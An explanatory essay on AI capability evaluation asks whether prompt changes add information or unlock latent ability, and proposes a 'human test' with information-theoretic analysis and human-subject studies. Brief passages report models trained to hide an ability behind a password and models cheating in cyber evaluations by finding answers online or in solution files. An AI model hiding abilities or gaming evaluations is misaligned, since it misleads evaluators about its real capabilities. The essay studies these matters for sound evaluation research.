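# Using human performance to test whether an elicitation adds information

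## What elicitation is, and why it matters whether it adds information

In AI testing, elicitation is any change to a model's prompt, tools or training made to bring out the best performance it is capable of. Evaluators need it because a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, often does much worse on a plain request than on a well-prepared one. When better preparation raises the score, the model may have had an ability it did not show under its default prompt (a latent ability), or the prompt may have contained part of the answer. The human test is one proposed way to tell these apart. Evaluators ask whether the same change would help a person do the task better. If so, the change counts as adding information, and if not, as only unlocking ability.

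### Capability evaluations and their scores

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure what a model can do in some area. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or attacks on a mock computer network, and the result is usually a single number, such as the percentage solved.

Translating "I miss you" into French is a small example. The answer is *Tu me manques*, which is literally closer to "you are missing to me". Learners often try the word-for-word *Je te manque*, which means "you miss me". An evaluator who types only "I miss you" into a chatbot will probably get a sympathetic reply and no French, but that wouldn't show that the model can't translate the sentence.

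Much smaller differences can matter too. According to Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changes in prompt formatting alone moved the accuracy of some open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Those models are now old, but current models' results depend a lot on how much computation the evaluator allows, measured in tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model reads and writes). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, measured this effect in mid-2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2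 hours to 14.

NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators always score every model's answers in the same way. Prompts and settings need not always be the same, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's low score is then weak evidence of what it can do. How far to standardise them depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the same reason, NAAIMES does not require evaluators to look for the upper limit of an ability in every elicitation experiment. An evaluator who cares about typical use can stop at the level typical users would reach.

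### Four common interventions

A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples. The evaluator might pair "Good morning" with *Bonjour* and "I see you" with *Je te vois* before presenting "I miss you".

Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Here the evaluator would ask the model to work out who is missing whom before translating.

Role framing means telling the model to answer as a certain kind of person: "You are a professional French translator."

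A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries or a plan. A translation scaffold might let the model look up words in a dictionary, have it translate its French draft back into English, and make it try again if the result doesn't match the original.

In practice evaluators combine these. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. The evaluation organisation METR (2024) also asks for the best available scaffolding and tools. The gains can be large. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering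 problems, by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

### Where a gain comes from

When an intervention improves performance, the gain may come from specification, task knowledge, or more computation, and we can't tell which from its name. Specification and task knowledge are kinds of task information, meaning content that reduces uncertainty about the right answers, given what the receiver already knows.

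Specification is the part that covers which task the evaluator wants done and in what format. For "I miss you", it includes that the evaluator wants French, only the translation without a grammar lesson, and the familiar *tu* (*Vous me manquez* is equally good French, for someone the speaker addresses formally). A model with perfect French can fail if any of these details is missing.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) give an even simpler case in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "A simple addition problem", or "2 × 2", depending on what the questioner wants, and one solved example can show which. They also calculate how much a learner can gain from one example. Suppose it considers *m* possible rules for the task equally likely, then sees an example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about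 the rule falls by log₂ *m* bits. With 16 candidate rules that is 4 bits, even if the answer in the example is only a yes or no. A single example can therefore raise the score a lot without teaching any skill, because the model could already follow all 16 rules and only needed to know which one to use.

Task knowledge is information about how to do the task or what the answers are. A note that the French verb *manquer* takes the missed person as its subject is task knowledge. So is the solved example "She misses him", *Il lui manque*, which could easily appear in a few-shot prompt. The prompt with *Bonjour* is also a few-shot prompt, but only the one with *Il lui manque* contains the grammar that the test sentence needs. The example is informative only to a receiver that did not already know that grammar. A model that did know it may still score higher after seeing the example, but not because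 it learned the grammar from it.

More computation or effort adds no content. For example, a model translating "I miss you" into French might draft *Je te manque*, translate it back, find that it means "you miss me", and correct it using only information it already had.

Real interventions, such as retries, often mix these. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was also told whether the answer was correct (or its score, on a medical benchmark with graded marks). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, repeated attempts added 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 with it, so about 16 points depended on a signal from outside the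 model. Some of that difference may still be effort, since a model is more likely to keep searching after learning that its answer is wrong than after learning only that it was saved. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, the difference was much smaller (12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it), and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no significant effect on success.

Some of the 9.3 points also came from information rather than computation. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was right, so the grader selected the correct answer for the model. When they counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The same concern applies to any method in which the model generates many answers and something else chooses the best, because the choice adds information if it is made using the answer key.

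### The Codex definition of capability

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, Chen and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to define capability to include latent ability. They needed this definition to show that Codex sometimes wrote worse code than it could.

They define a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform it. Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that somebody can get the model to perform the task by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used, by surgery on the model itself, or by any other technique that "harnesses" abilities the model already has without adding new ones. The second is that the model can do a different task that requires this one. For example, a model that accurately summarises an English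 love letter in French can presumably translate "I miss you".

Chen and colleagues gave Codex new programming problems preceded by three solved problems with correct solutions, three with subtly buggy solutions, or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. Because correct examples brought out better code, the researchers concluded that Codex had already been capable of writing it.

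This holds only if the correct examples drew out an ability the model already had rather than teaching it a new one. That's a fair assumption here, because the prompt never contained the problem under test and three short functions can teach little about programming. But the definition depends on the distinction between harnessing and adding, and it gives no way to tell which of the two a given technique did. Its wording also leaves unclear whether the distinction applies to prompt engineering or only to the "other technique" at the end of the list. If prompt engineering always counts, then a prompt that contains the answer, *Tu me manques*, proves that the model can translate the sentence.

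The allowance for fine-tuning is also loose. An entire French course would be a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large model, but nobody would say that a model which needed the course had known French beforehand. And because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, a model that fails them may still have the ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledged "various problems and subtleties" in a footnote to their definition of misalignment, which is built on this one.

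### Two ways to get it wrong

An evaluator can mistakenly credit the model with information that the prompt supplied. If the prompt included the note on *manquer*, a correct translation shows that the model can apply a rule it was given, which is a real ability but a smaller one than knowing French.

The standard precaution against prompts that inflate scores doesn't catch this. NAAIMES warns that elicitation can overfit if an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until it suits the particular questions in the test. The remedy is to split the questions into separate sets: 2 to 5 questions for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the final run. The final run exposes a prompt that works only on the questions used to tune it. A grammar note would pass, because it helps just as much with the held-out sentences. Models can also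 find answers that nobody meant to supply, for instance by searching for the benchmark online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The opposite error is to miss an ability that a simple prompt would bring out. Donoway and colleagues explain why this error matters for safety. Before elicitation, a latent ability and an absent one can look exactly the same, since the model fails either way. If the ability is latent, a little data and computation may be enough to bring it out, so people with few resources could do it. If it is absent, someone must first obtain the information needed to teach it, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. A developer who releases a model because it failed a test on, say, building a weapon is relying on that barrier, but can't tell from the test alone whether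 it exists. Donoway and colleagues use theory and toy models to support the claim that a failed test can hide a latent ability, but they don't estimate how often dangerous abilities are latent.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a large enough change to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. In the post's tests, a run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

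Whether a gain came from the model or the prompt matters for safety because evaluators are usually trying to judge what people they have never met could do with the model, using prompts those people will write themselves. AISI treats this as part of elicitation, and notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, computing resources, and the subject expertise needed to write effective prompts and assess the output. A novice may not be able to reproduce a gain that came from knowledge a specialist put into the prompt, but anyone can add "think step by step". For a known prompt that anyone can copy, the source seems to matter little, because the model and the prompt can do the same harm together whichever contributed more.

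### Elicitation at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI describes elicitation experiments as designed to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, and it mainly wants to avoid underestimating abilities that bear on risk. It cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much training compute. Researchers following its checklist set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the material they use for tuning, and report negative as well as positive results. They also look for gross failures that are easy to fix, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help, including chain-of-thought. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly between models or tasks.

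AISI now tests the most advanced models at several token budgets and reports how performance changes as the budget grows. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. This addresses one source of underestimation, but the appendix to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists others: the institute often has no access to fine-tuning, uses less computation than it could, and does not always build a scaffold for the task at hand.

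However, the definition covers both "unlock" and "enhance", which mean different things. A comparison with a baseline shows the size of a gain but not its source. If a dictionary and an instruction to take more care each raised a translation score by ten points, the two results would look the same, even though only the dictionary could have given the model information it lacked.

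## How the human test works and what it assumes

The human test compares the model's score with a baseline, then checks whether the same help also raises people's scores. Suppose a dictionary and an instruction to take more care both raise the model's score. If only the dictionary also raises people's scores, the evaluator concludes that the dictionary added information and that the instruction unlocked an ability the model already had.

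### The procedure

The evaluator first specifies the task, the population and the intervention. The task includes the questions and the scoring rule. The population is the group of people who stand in for the model. The intervention is the exact prompt, example or tool under test.

The model effect is the model's score with the intervention minus its score without it. The human effect is the same difference in people's scores, which an experimenter can measure by giving the intervention to a randomly chosen half of them. Guessing the human effect is much quicker, but the guess may be wrong. When the model effect is positive, the test's result on whether the intervention adds information depends on the human effect.

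Suppose a model is asked to translate 20 English sentences about missing someone into French, and the intervention is a note that *manquer* takes the missed person as its subject. (The scores here are invented.) The note raises the model's score from 8 to 17. It also raises the average score of English speakers in their first year of French from 5 to 15, so an evaluator who tested them would conclude that the note added information. Professional translators would score 20 with or without the note, so an evaluator who tested them instead would conclude that it unlocked a latent ability. The conclusion depends on which humans the evaluator tests, even though the model and the note are the same.

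### Earlier forms of the idea

No single paper seems to have introduced the test. The worry behind it goes back at least to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. A commenter on the LessWrong post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* suspected that the demonstrations that spread furthest would be the ones where it was hardest to see how much of the work a human had done in the prompt.

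Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, came closer to the test. They advised prompt writers to look for text they would expect a person to continue in the desired way. They also argued that a few translated sentences are too little to learn a language from, so examples that improve GPT-3's translations must mostly be directing it to a task it has already learned. This is nearly the reasoning of the human test, but Reynolds and McDonell imagined a person to write better prompts, not to find out where a gain came from.

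Anthropic's guide for Claude users, *Prompting best practices*, has a "key test" that also relies on a person. The user asks a colleague who has little context to follow the prompt. If the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This checks only the specification, since a colleague may understand a request for a French translation without knowing any French. METR applies a related standard to superficial failures, which an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct.

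The closest parallel to the human test is in school and university exams, where examiners often have to decide whether a student with a disability may have extra time, a calculator or someone to read the questions aloud. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, separates target skills, which the exam is meant to measure, from access skills, which a student needs to take it. For example, reading the questions aloud in a history exam makes up for poor sight without giving the student any historical knowledge. Lovett recommends updated versions of five questions that S. E. Phillips published in 1994, one of which is whether the change would also help students without disabilities do better.

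The rule behind that question is called the interaction hypothesis. A good accommodation should raise the scores of students who need it and do little or nothing for everyone else. The human test has the same structure, with the model in place of the students who need help and people in place of everyone else.

Evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) lists 14 experimental studies of students with disabilities, taken from a review by Sireci and colleagues that the Council commissioned. Six found the predicted pattern, two found it in part, and six did not. In four of the six that did not, the accommodation didn't help the students with disabilities. Sireci and colleagues judged the hypothesis to be "on shaky ground" because students without disabilities typically benefit too, especially from extra time. They suggested a weaker rule,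 that students who need the accommodation should gain more than the others.

The National Research Council also objected to the logic, using the example of a spelling test in which students may ask for a dictionary. Suppose students still learning English improve and native speakers don't, perhaps because the native speakers were already close to full marks. Under the interaction hypothesis, the dictionary would be acceptable, even though it contains every answer. The Council concluded that examiners need separate evidence of what the students can do. College grades provided such evidence for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Students with learning disabilities who took it with extended time later got lower grades than their scores predicted, and the gap grew with the amount of extra time, so their scores had probably been too high.

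If an accommodation helps everyone, Lovett says the examiner should reconsider whether it interferes with the target skill, or consider giving it to everyone. The general benefit isn't decisive by itself. Similarly, if a prompt improves human performance, an evaluator could treat that as a reason to examine what the prompt contains.

### The four combinations

| Human effect | Model effect | Verdict of the human test | Example |
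|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Added information | The key to a cipher |
| No | Yes | Unlocked latent ability | A password |
| Yes | No | None, as there is no gain to explain | A grammar note for a model that knows the grammar |
| No | No | None, as there is no gain to explain | An encrypted answer that neither can read |

Suppose the task is to read a message in which each letter stands for another, and the intervention is a list of the substitutions. The list helps both people and models, and it clearly adds information.

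"Take your time" may also help both models and people. METR's examples of easily fixed failures include a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. One fix is to tell the model how much budget remains and remind it to check. *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* (Weiner, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who need more than the allotted time do as well as the others, or better, when they get it. Researchers are still studying who benefits most. The trial protocol *Efficacy of Extended Time on Exams for College Students and Applicants* predicts that 50% more time will raise scores overall, and will raise them most for students with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. So the human test would probably class "take your time" as added information, even though the phrase contains nothing about how to do the task and at most indicates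 that there is no penalty for a slow answer.

A password is the clearest case in which only the model improves. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, as in *The Elicitation Game*. The same password does not raise a person's score, so the test's verdict is that the password unlocked an ability the model already had, which is correct.

But the same pattern can appear when the prompt contains the whole answer. Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and it turns *Tu me manques* into VHUgbWUgbWFucXVlcw==. Many language models can decode this, but almost nobody can do it by eye. If an evaluator put that string in the prompt, the model would improve and people would not, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model knew how to translate the sentence.

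If an elicitation helps people but not the model, the evaluator has no gain to explain, but the result shows that the two respond differently. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models were given an auxiliary exercise that had improved people's teaching in earlier work. The models carried it out as intended, but it didn't reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse. They already taught well without it, so they may have had little room to improve.

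When neither the human nor the model improves, the intervention may be irrelevant, both may already know what it contains, or neither may be able to use it, as with a strongly encrypted copy of the answer.

### Information depends on the receiver

These cases come apart because the same text can inform one reader and not another. Information theory can express this. For a receiver R, who may be a person or a model, the task information in an intervention is

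I(Y; Z | X, K_R) = H(Y | X, K_R) − H(Y | X, Z, K_R)

Y stands for the correct answers, Z for the intervention, X for the task as given, and K_R for what the receiver already knows. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit. The first term on the right-hand side is the receiver's uncertainty about the answers before the intervention, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

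A learner who thinks *Je te manque* and *Tu me manques* equally likely starts with one bit of uncertainty. The note on *manquer* removes it, so the note carries one bit for that learner. A fluent speaker starts with no uncertainty, and the same note carries zero bits. (Strictly, the formula averages over the notes the receiver might have been given. A note that the receiver could predict word for word would tell it nothing.)

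Write P for the person and M for the model. The human test goes from people's scores to a claim about the model in three steps:

1. People's scores rose, so I(Y; Z | X, K_P) is above zero.
2. Therefore I(Y; Z | X, K_M) is above zero too.
3. Therefore that information is what raised the model's score.

The first step fails for "Take your time", because this instruction can raise scores without adding any information. The second step depends on K_R, which appears in both terms of the formula. For the two amounts to be equal in general, the person and the model must start and end with the same uncertainty. This means they must lack the same knowledge and be able to use the same content to fill the gap.

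If the person doesn't know the rule for *manquer* and the model does, the note carries one bit for the person and none for the model. Any improvement in the model's performance then has another cause, such as a reminder to attend to the verb, and the test gives a false positive. If the person knows the rule and the model doesn't, the note carries one bit for the model and none for the person, and the test gives a false negative, as it did with the professional translators.

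A model that knows more than the people in the experiment can still get more out of a hint than they do, because some knowledge makes a hint more informative. Suppose the right answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. A helper tosses a coin and sends the right answer if it lands heads or the opposite if it lands tails. For a receiver who didn't see the coin, the message "no" carries zero bits, since the right answer is still equally likely to be yes or no. A receiver who saw it can work out the answer, so the same message carries one bit. Knowing Base64 gives the model the same kind of advantage.

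The people and the model need to be alike only in what affects their answers and how they interpret the hint. They can differ widely on unrelated subjects, such as chemistry. This condition is therefore easier to meet for a narrow task with a simple hint than for a long research project.

The third step can fail even when the second is sound. A prompt may give the model both a useful fact and an instruction to check its work, and the instruction may have caused the gain.

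### Usable information

The formula above assumes a receiver that works out everything that follows from what it has, which real receivers don't do. If a model's knowledge of French implies the right translation, then by this definition the model has no uncertainty about the translation, even if it usually gets it wrong. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from an intercepted encrypted message. In the standard theory, the encrypted message therefore contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one.

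Their solution is to limit the receiver to a predictive family, V, which is the set of prediction rules it is able to use. A rule takes an input and assigns a probability to each possible answer. If it gives the right answer a probability of *p*, its cost is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and 1/8 costs three. The receiver's uncertainty, H_V, is the lowest average cost that any rule in the family can achieve. The usable information in an input X is the amount by which seeing it lowers that cost:

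I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the receiver can always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative on average, although an input can still make the right answer look less likely on a single question.

In the standard theory, processing a message can never increase the information it contains about something else, but it can increase the usable information. For a receiver that can't break the code, an encrypted message describing plans has almost no usable information about those plans, and decrypting it creates some. Similarly, a worked solution to an algebra problem follows entirely from the question, so it gives a perfect reasoner no new information, but it can be very informative to a student or a model that couldn't have found it. Under the human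 test, the solution would count as added information, which seems right for any receiver that isn't a perfect reasoner.

An intervention comes on top of a question that the receiver already has, so the evaluator needs a version that subtracts what the question alone provides. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed one to measure what a neural network's internal representation of a word contains beyond the word's identity. With the question X as the baseline, it becomes

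I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z)

The family V represents both what the receiver knows and how it can use that knowledge. People and models have different families, so the human result applies to a model only if Z helps both families to a similar degree. A Base64 hint fails this condition because the model's family includes rules that decode it, while most people's families don't. "Take your time" has almost no useful content as Z, but it enlarges V because a receiver with more time can use more elaborate rules.

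Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured such a split between people and machines on Etsy, an online marketplace. They asked an AI model to select or pass over each product and estimated how much usable information the listing's text contained about that decision. Listings created after the release of ChatGPT had 0.143 bits more than earlier ones, out of a possible increase of 0.355. For human buyers and their own decisions, the estimated change was −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014, so there may have been no change. The AI measure concerns what the AI would choose, not which answer is right, so it isn't task information. The human figure also relies on people's own estimates of how predictable their choices were. Still, the study shows that the usable information in a text can change a lot for a machine while staying about the same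 for people.

Usable information doesn't fully settle whether an ability was latent, because the evaluator must first choose the family V, which means deciding which abilities count as the model's own. If V includes everything the model could do under some prompt, a password adds no usable information, since the best rule was already available. The same password adds a great deal if V includes only what the model does under its default prompt.

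### The test as a diagnostic with error rates

Because the conditions will rarely hold exactly, it makes sense to treat the human test like a medical test, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. An evaluator needs to know how often people improve when an intervention did add information for the model, how often they improve when it didn't, and how often interventions add information overall.

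In a hypothetical example, 100 interventions raise a model's score, and 50 of them add information. People improve with 80% of those 50 and with 30% of the other 50.

| | People improve | People don't improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added information | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Did not add information | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

People improve in 55 of the 100 cases, and the elicitation adds information in 40 of those, so a positive result raises the probability of added information from 50% to about 73%. People don't improve in the other 45 cases, but the elicitation adds information in 10 of them, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 22%. An evaluator who treated every result as certain would still be wrong in 25 of the 100 cases.

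The starting proportion matters just as much. If only 20 of the 100 interventions had added information, people would improve in 16 of those 20 cases and in 24 of the other 80, so a positive result would be right only 40% of the time. If 80 had added information, a positive result would be right about 91% of the time, but after a negative result there would still be a 53% chance that the intervention had added information. We should therefore trust a positive result less when the prompt is a short reminder than when it is a ten-page manual written by a specialist.

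To estimate the real rates, researchers would need interventions where they already know the source of the gain, such as passwords that unlock abilities they hid in the model and facts they know it never saw.

### Why use it, and how to improve it

The main argument for the test is that it is quick and easy to run. An evaluator can take a minute or two to read a prompt and judge whether it would help a particular kind of person, and even a small experiment on people needs no access to the model's internals. This matters to outside evaluators, who may only be able to send a model text and read its replies. The test also gets the clear cases right without a theory of information, since a prompt with the answer written in plain English would help people and a meaningless password wouldn't. Its errors come mostly from differences in knowledge, reading ability and time, which evaluators can reduce.

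An evaluator can match the human's knowledge to the model's by first testing both on what the intervention says. For the note on *manquer*, the evaluator could ask each of them, in a separate session, which word is the subject of *Tu me manques*. If the model answers correctly, the right comparison is with people who also know the answer. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have failed to show this knowledge too. Reynolds and McDonell describe GPT-3's replies as less like one person's than like a sample of the ways any person might have continued the text. This makes matching harder, because a model can write like a beginner after one prompt and like a translator after another, and it isn't obvious which of them the human should match.

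If people and the model differ only in which formats they can read, the evaluator can translate. For example, the evaluator should decode the Base64 hint and show people the ordinary French text. Translation doesn't help if the model can absorb a 500-page manual during the test and the people can't.

To equalize time, the evaluator can give everyone the same generous limit and tell them to use it. The comparison group can also get a text of the same length that is unrelated to the answers, so both groups have something extra to read. The model should have the same token budget in both conditions. If these changes cut the share of people who improve without added information from 30% to 10%, a positive result in the invented example would be right in 40 of 45 cases, or about 89%.

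The evaluator can also test specification and task knowledge separately. Call the specification in the prompt S and the task knowledge T. Information theory allows the total to be split into two parts:

I(Y; S, T | X, K_R) = I(Y; S | X, K_R) + I(Y; T | X, S, K_R)

The first part is the information the receiver gets from the specification, and the second is what the task knowledge adds once the receiver has the specification. In practice, the evaluator would give everyone a full description of the task and format before comparing scores with and without the rest of the prompt. The instruction "Translate into informal French and reply with the translation only" would help a professional translator, who would otherwise have to guess what to do with "I miss you", so the simple version of the test classes it as added information. That is correct, but it doesn't suggest that the translator or the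 model needed to know more French.

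## Measuring the effect on people instead of guessing it

Evaluators who apply the human test usually guess how the elicitation would affect people's performance. Two papers from Brown University show how one such guess compared with a measurement. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) judged language models against what they expected people to do. Two years later, they and two colleagues tried the same kinds of prompt on people and found that one of the main expectations was wrong.

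### What the researchers expected

The task was natural language inference, in which the reader sees two sentences and says whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The museum opened a second branch in Lyon" implies that the museum has a branch in Lyon, but not that the branch is popular.

Webson and Pavlick put sentence pairs into more than 30 prompts. Some described the task properly, some asked for a different task, some inserted an unrelated remark, and some added nothing. They reasoned that a person who understood the instructions should do better with the proper ones than with any of the others. But most of the models did about as well with some of the bad prompts as with the proper ones. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with a prompt that asked about grammar. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that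 answered the grammar question would have given the same answer every time and scored 52.7%.

Another prompt contained only a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Webson and Pavlick found it "difficult to imagine" a person scoring 72% with it, and took results like this as a reason to doubt that models understand instructions as people do. Their argument is close to the human test because it compares a measured effect on models with an imagined effect on people.

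### What people did

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They combined 22 prompts with sentence pairs to make 194 items.

| Prompt type | Prompts | Items | Example of the added text | People's accuracy on the inference task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
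| Instructive | 5 | 60 | "Are we justified in saying that…?" | High |
| Misleading | 10 | 50 | "Is the above paragraph a piece of sports news?" | Low |
| Irrelevant | 5 | 60 | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | About as high as with instructive prompts |
| Null | 2 | 24 | None | Lower than with instructive prompts |

For the misleading items, the researchers chose sentence pairs where the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers. One passage explained that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. Participants were asked whether "A female rabbit is called a buck" shared many words with the passage. The sentence does share many words with the passage but doesn't follow from it, so the answer shows which task the participant was doing.

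Each participant saw only one test item, because a second might have given away what the researchers wanted. Participants then answered four control items, which checked that they could do both the inference task and the misleading ones. They earned $0.50 plus $0.10 for each correct answer, and got no feedback. Of the 597 people who responded, the researchers excluded 93 who finished all five questions in about 33 seconds or less. Including them made the results noisier but didn't change the pattern.

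People followed the misleading instructions. When the prompt asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, they answered that question and scored zero on the inference task. With the same prompt, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on the inference task, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, so the models often did inference when the prompt asked for something else. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other three models, although its behavior varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

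The irrelevant instructions made little difference to people. They scored 79% with the complaint about inflections, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. So Webson and Pavlick were right about misleading instructions but wrong about irrelevant ones. The 79% isn't directly comparable with the 72% they found hard to imagine, because the later experiment used sentence pairs chosen to be easy. It's also imprecise, because if every item got an equal share of the 504 remaining responses, only about 31 people saw that prompt, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 90%.

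People did worse with the null prompts, and punctuation is a more likely explanation than any benefit from an irrelevant remark about zoning. All five irrelevant prompts put the second sentence in quotation marks with a question mark after it, as did four of the five instructive prompts. The null prompts had neither, and one of them also reversed the order of the sentences. Even without an instruction, most readers can tell what to do when they see a quoted statement with a question mark above buttons marked "Yes" and "No".

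### The pilot with feedback

Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which students answered 32 items in a row, all with the same instruction. In one version, eight undergraduates learned after each answer whether it was right on the inference task. The other version gave no feedback, as a rough counterpart to studies that give models examples with random labels.

The one student with a proper instruction got all 32 right. Those who saw the remark about zoning did almost as well, with or without feedback. When the instruction asked whether the second sentence was a paraphrase of the passage, the student who got no feedback judged paraphrases and scored much lower on inference. The student who got feedback soon switched to the inference task, and afterwards described noticing that the second sentence didn't have to cover all the major details.

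The grammar instruction confused people more. One student with feedback worked out the real task, but another never settled on an interpretation and scored much lower. Some students without feedback began to doubt the instruction because every sentence they saw was grammatical. They decided that "grammatically correct" might also mean that the passage supported the sentence.

The pilot spread so few students over five instructions that it can't separate the effect of an instruction from the differences between the students who got it. It does show that people reinterpret an instruction when it doesn't seem to fit the questions. The researchers thought the trend was clear enough and didn't test a larger sample, which would have been expensive.

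### When people work out the task by themselves

Suppose an evaluator replaces the remark about zoning with "Are we justified in saying that…?" and a model's score rises. People's scores would hardly change, because they have already inferred the task from the layout. By the human test, we would conclude that the new instruction only unlocked a latent ability, even though it specifies the task and would give information to a model that hadn't inferred it.

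The same thing can happen with translation. If a worksheet has "I miss you" on the left and a blank line under the heading *Français* on the right, people who know French will fill in the French, so telling them to translate adds nothing. A model that sees the same worksheet as plain text might continue with another English sentence unless it is told to translate. If an intervention has no effect on people's performance, then, it may contain no task information, or people may have already worked out the information it contains.

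Misleading prompts can help show whether a correct instruction failed to help because people already knew what to do or because they didn't read it. People's scores fell sharply when the instruction named the wrong task, so they were reading the instructions and acting on them. An evaluator could add a group that gets a wrong specification, such as a request for Spanish when the task calls for French. If these people write Spanish, participants are paying attention to the instruction, and the correct version probably failed to help because they already knew what to do. If they write French anyway, they may not have read it. The evaluator could also show a few people the task without the instruction and ask what they think they are supposed to do.

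### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and no one seems to have directly replicated the experiments with current models and new participants. The closest later work tests only models. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) asked Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong answer on purpose. On a reading test for middle-school students, the smallest model still gave the right answer to about 96% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with about 4% for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Larger models didn't always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model ignored a request to double the answer more often than the next largest did. Still, the 2023 models' tendency to do the usual task whatever the prompt says seems to be mostly a weakness of small or old models.

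Other comparisons of people and models have had mixed results on how similarly the two respond to wording. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models were inconsistent in similar ways when given the same everyday reasoning problems in different framings. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, answers from one model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as participants' answers correlated with each other. But *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study by Schröder and colleagues in which small wording changes altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their ratings, while the models barely changed theirs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that people and models will react alike to a new prompt just because they did to an old one.

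The human results may not carry over to other tasks either. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that people may default to inference more naturally than to a task such as judging sentiment. People who see an irrelevant remark before a less obvious task might have no idea what to do.

### Choosing the participants

Which people to test depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. People whose knowledge matches the model's are best for testing whether a prompt gave the model information it lacked. Novices are the right choice for testing whether the prompt contains anything a beginner couldn't have written. Experts can show whether it contains anything new to people in the field, provided that, unlike the professional translators, they have room to improve.

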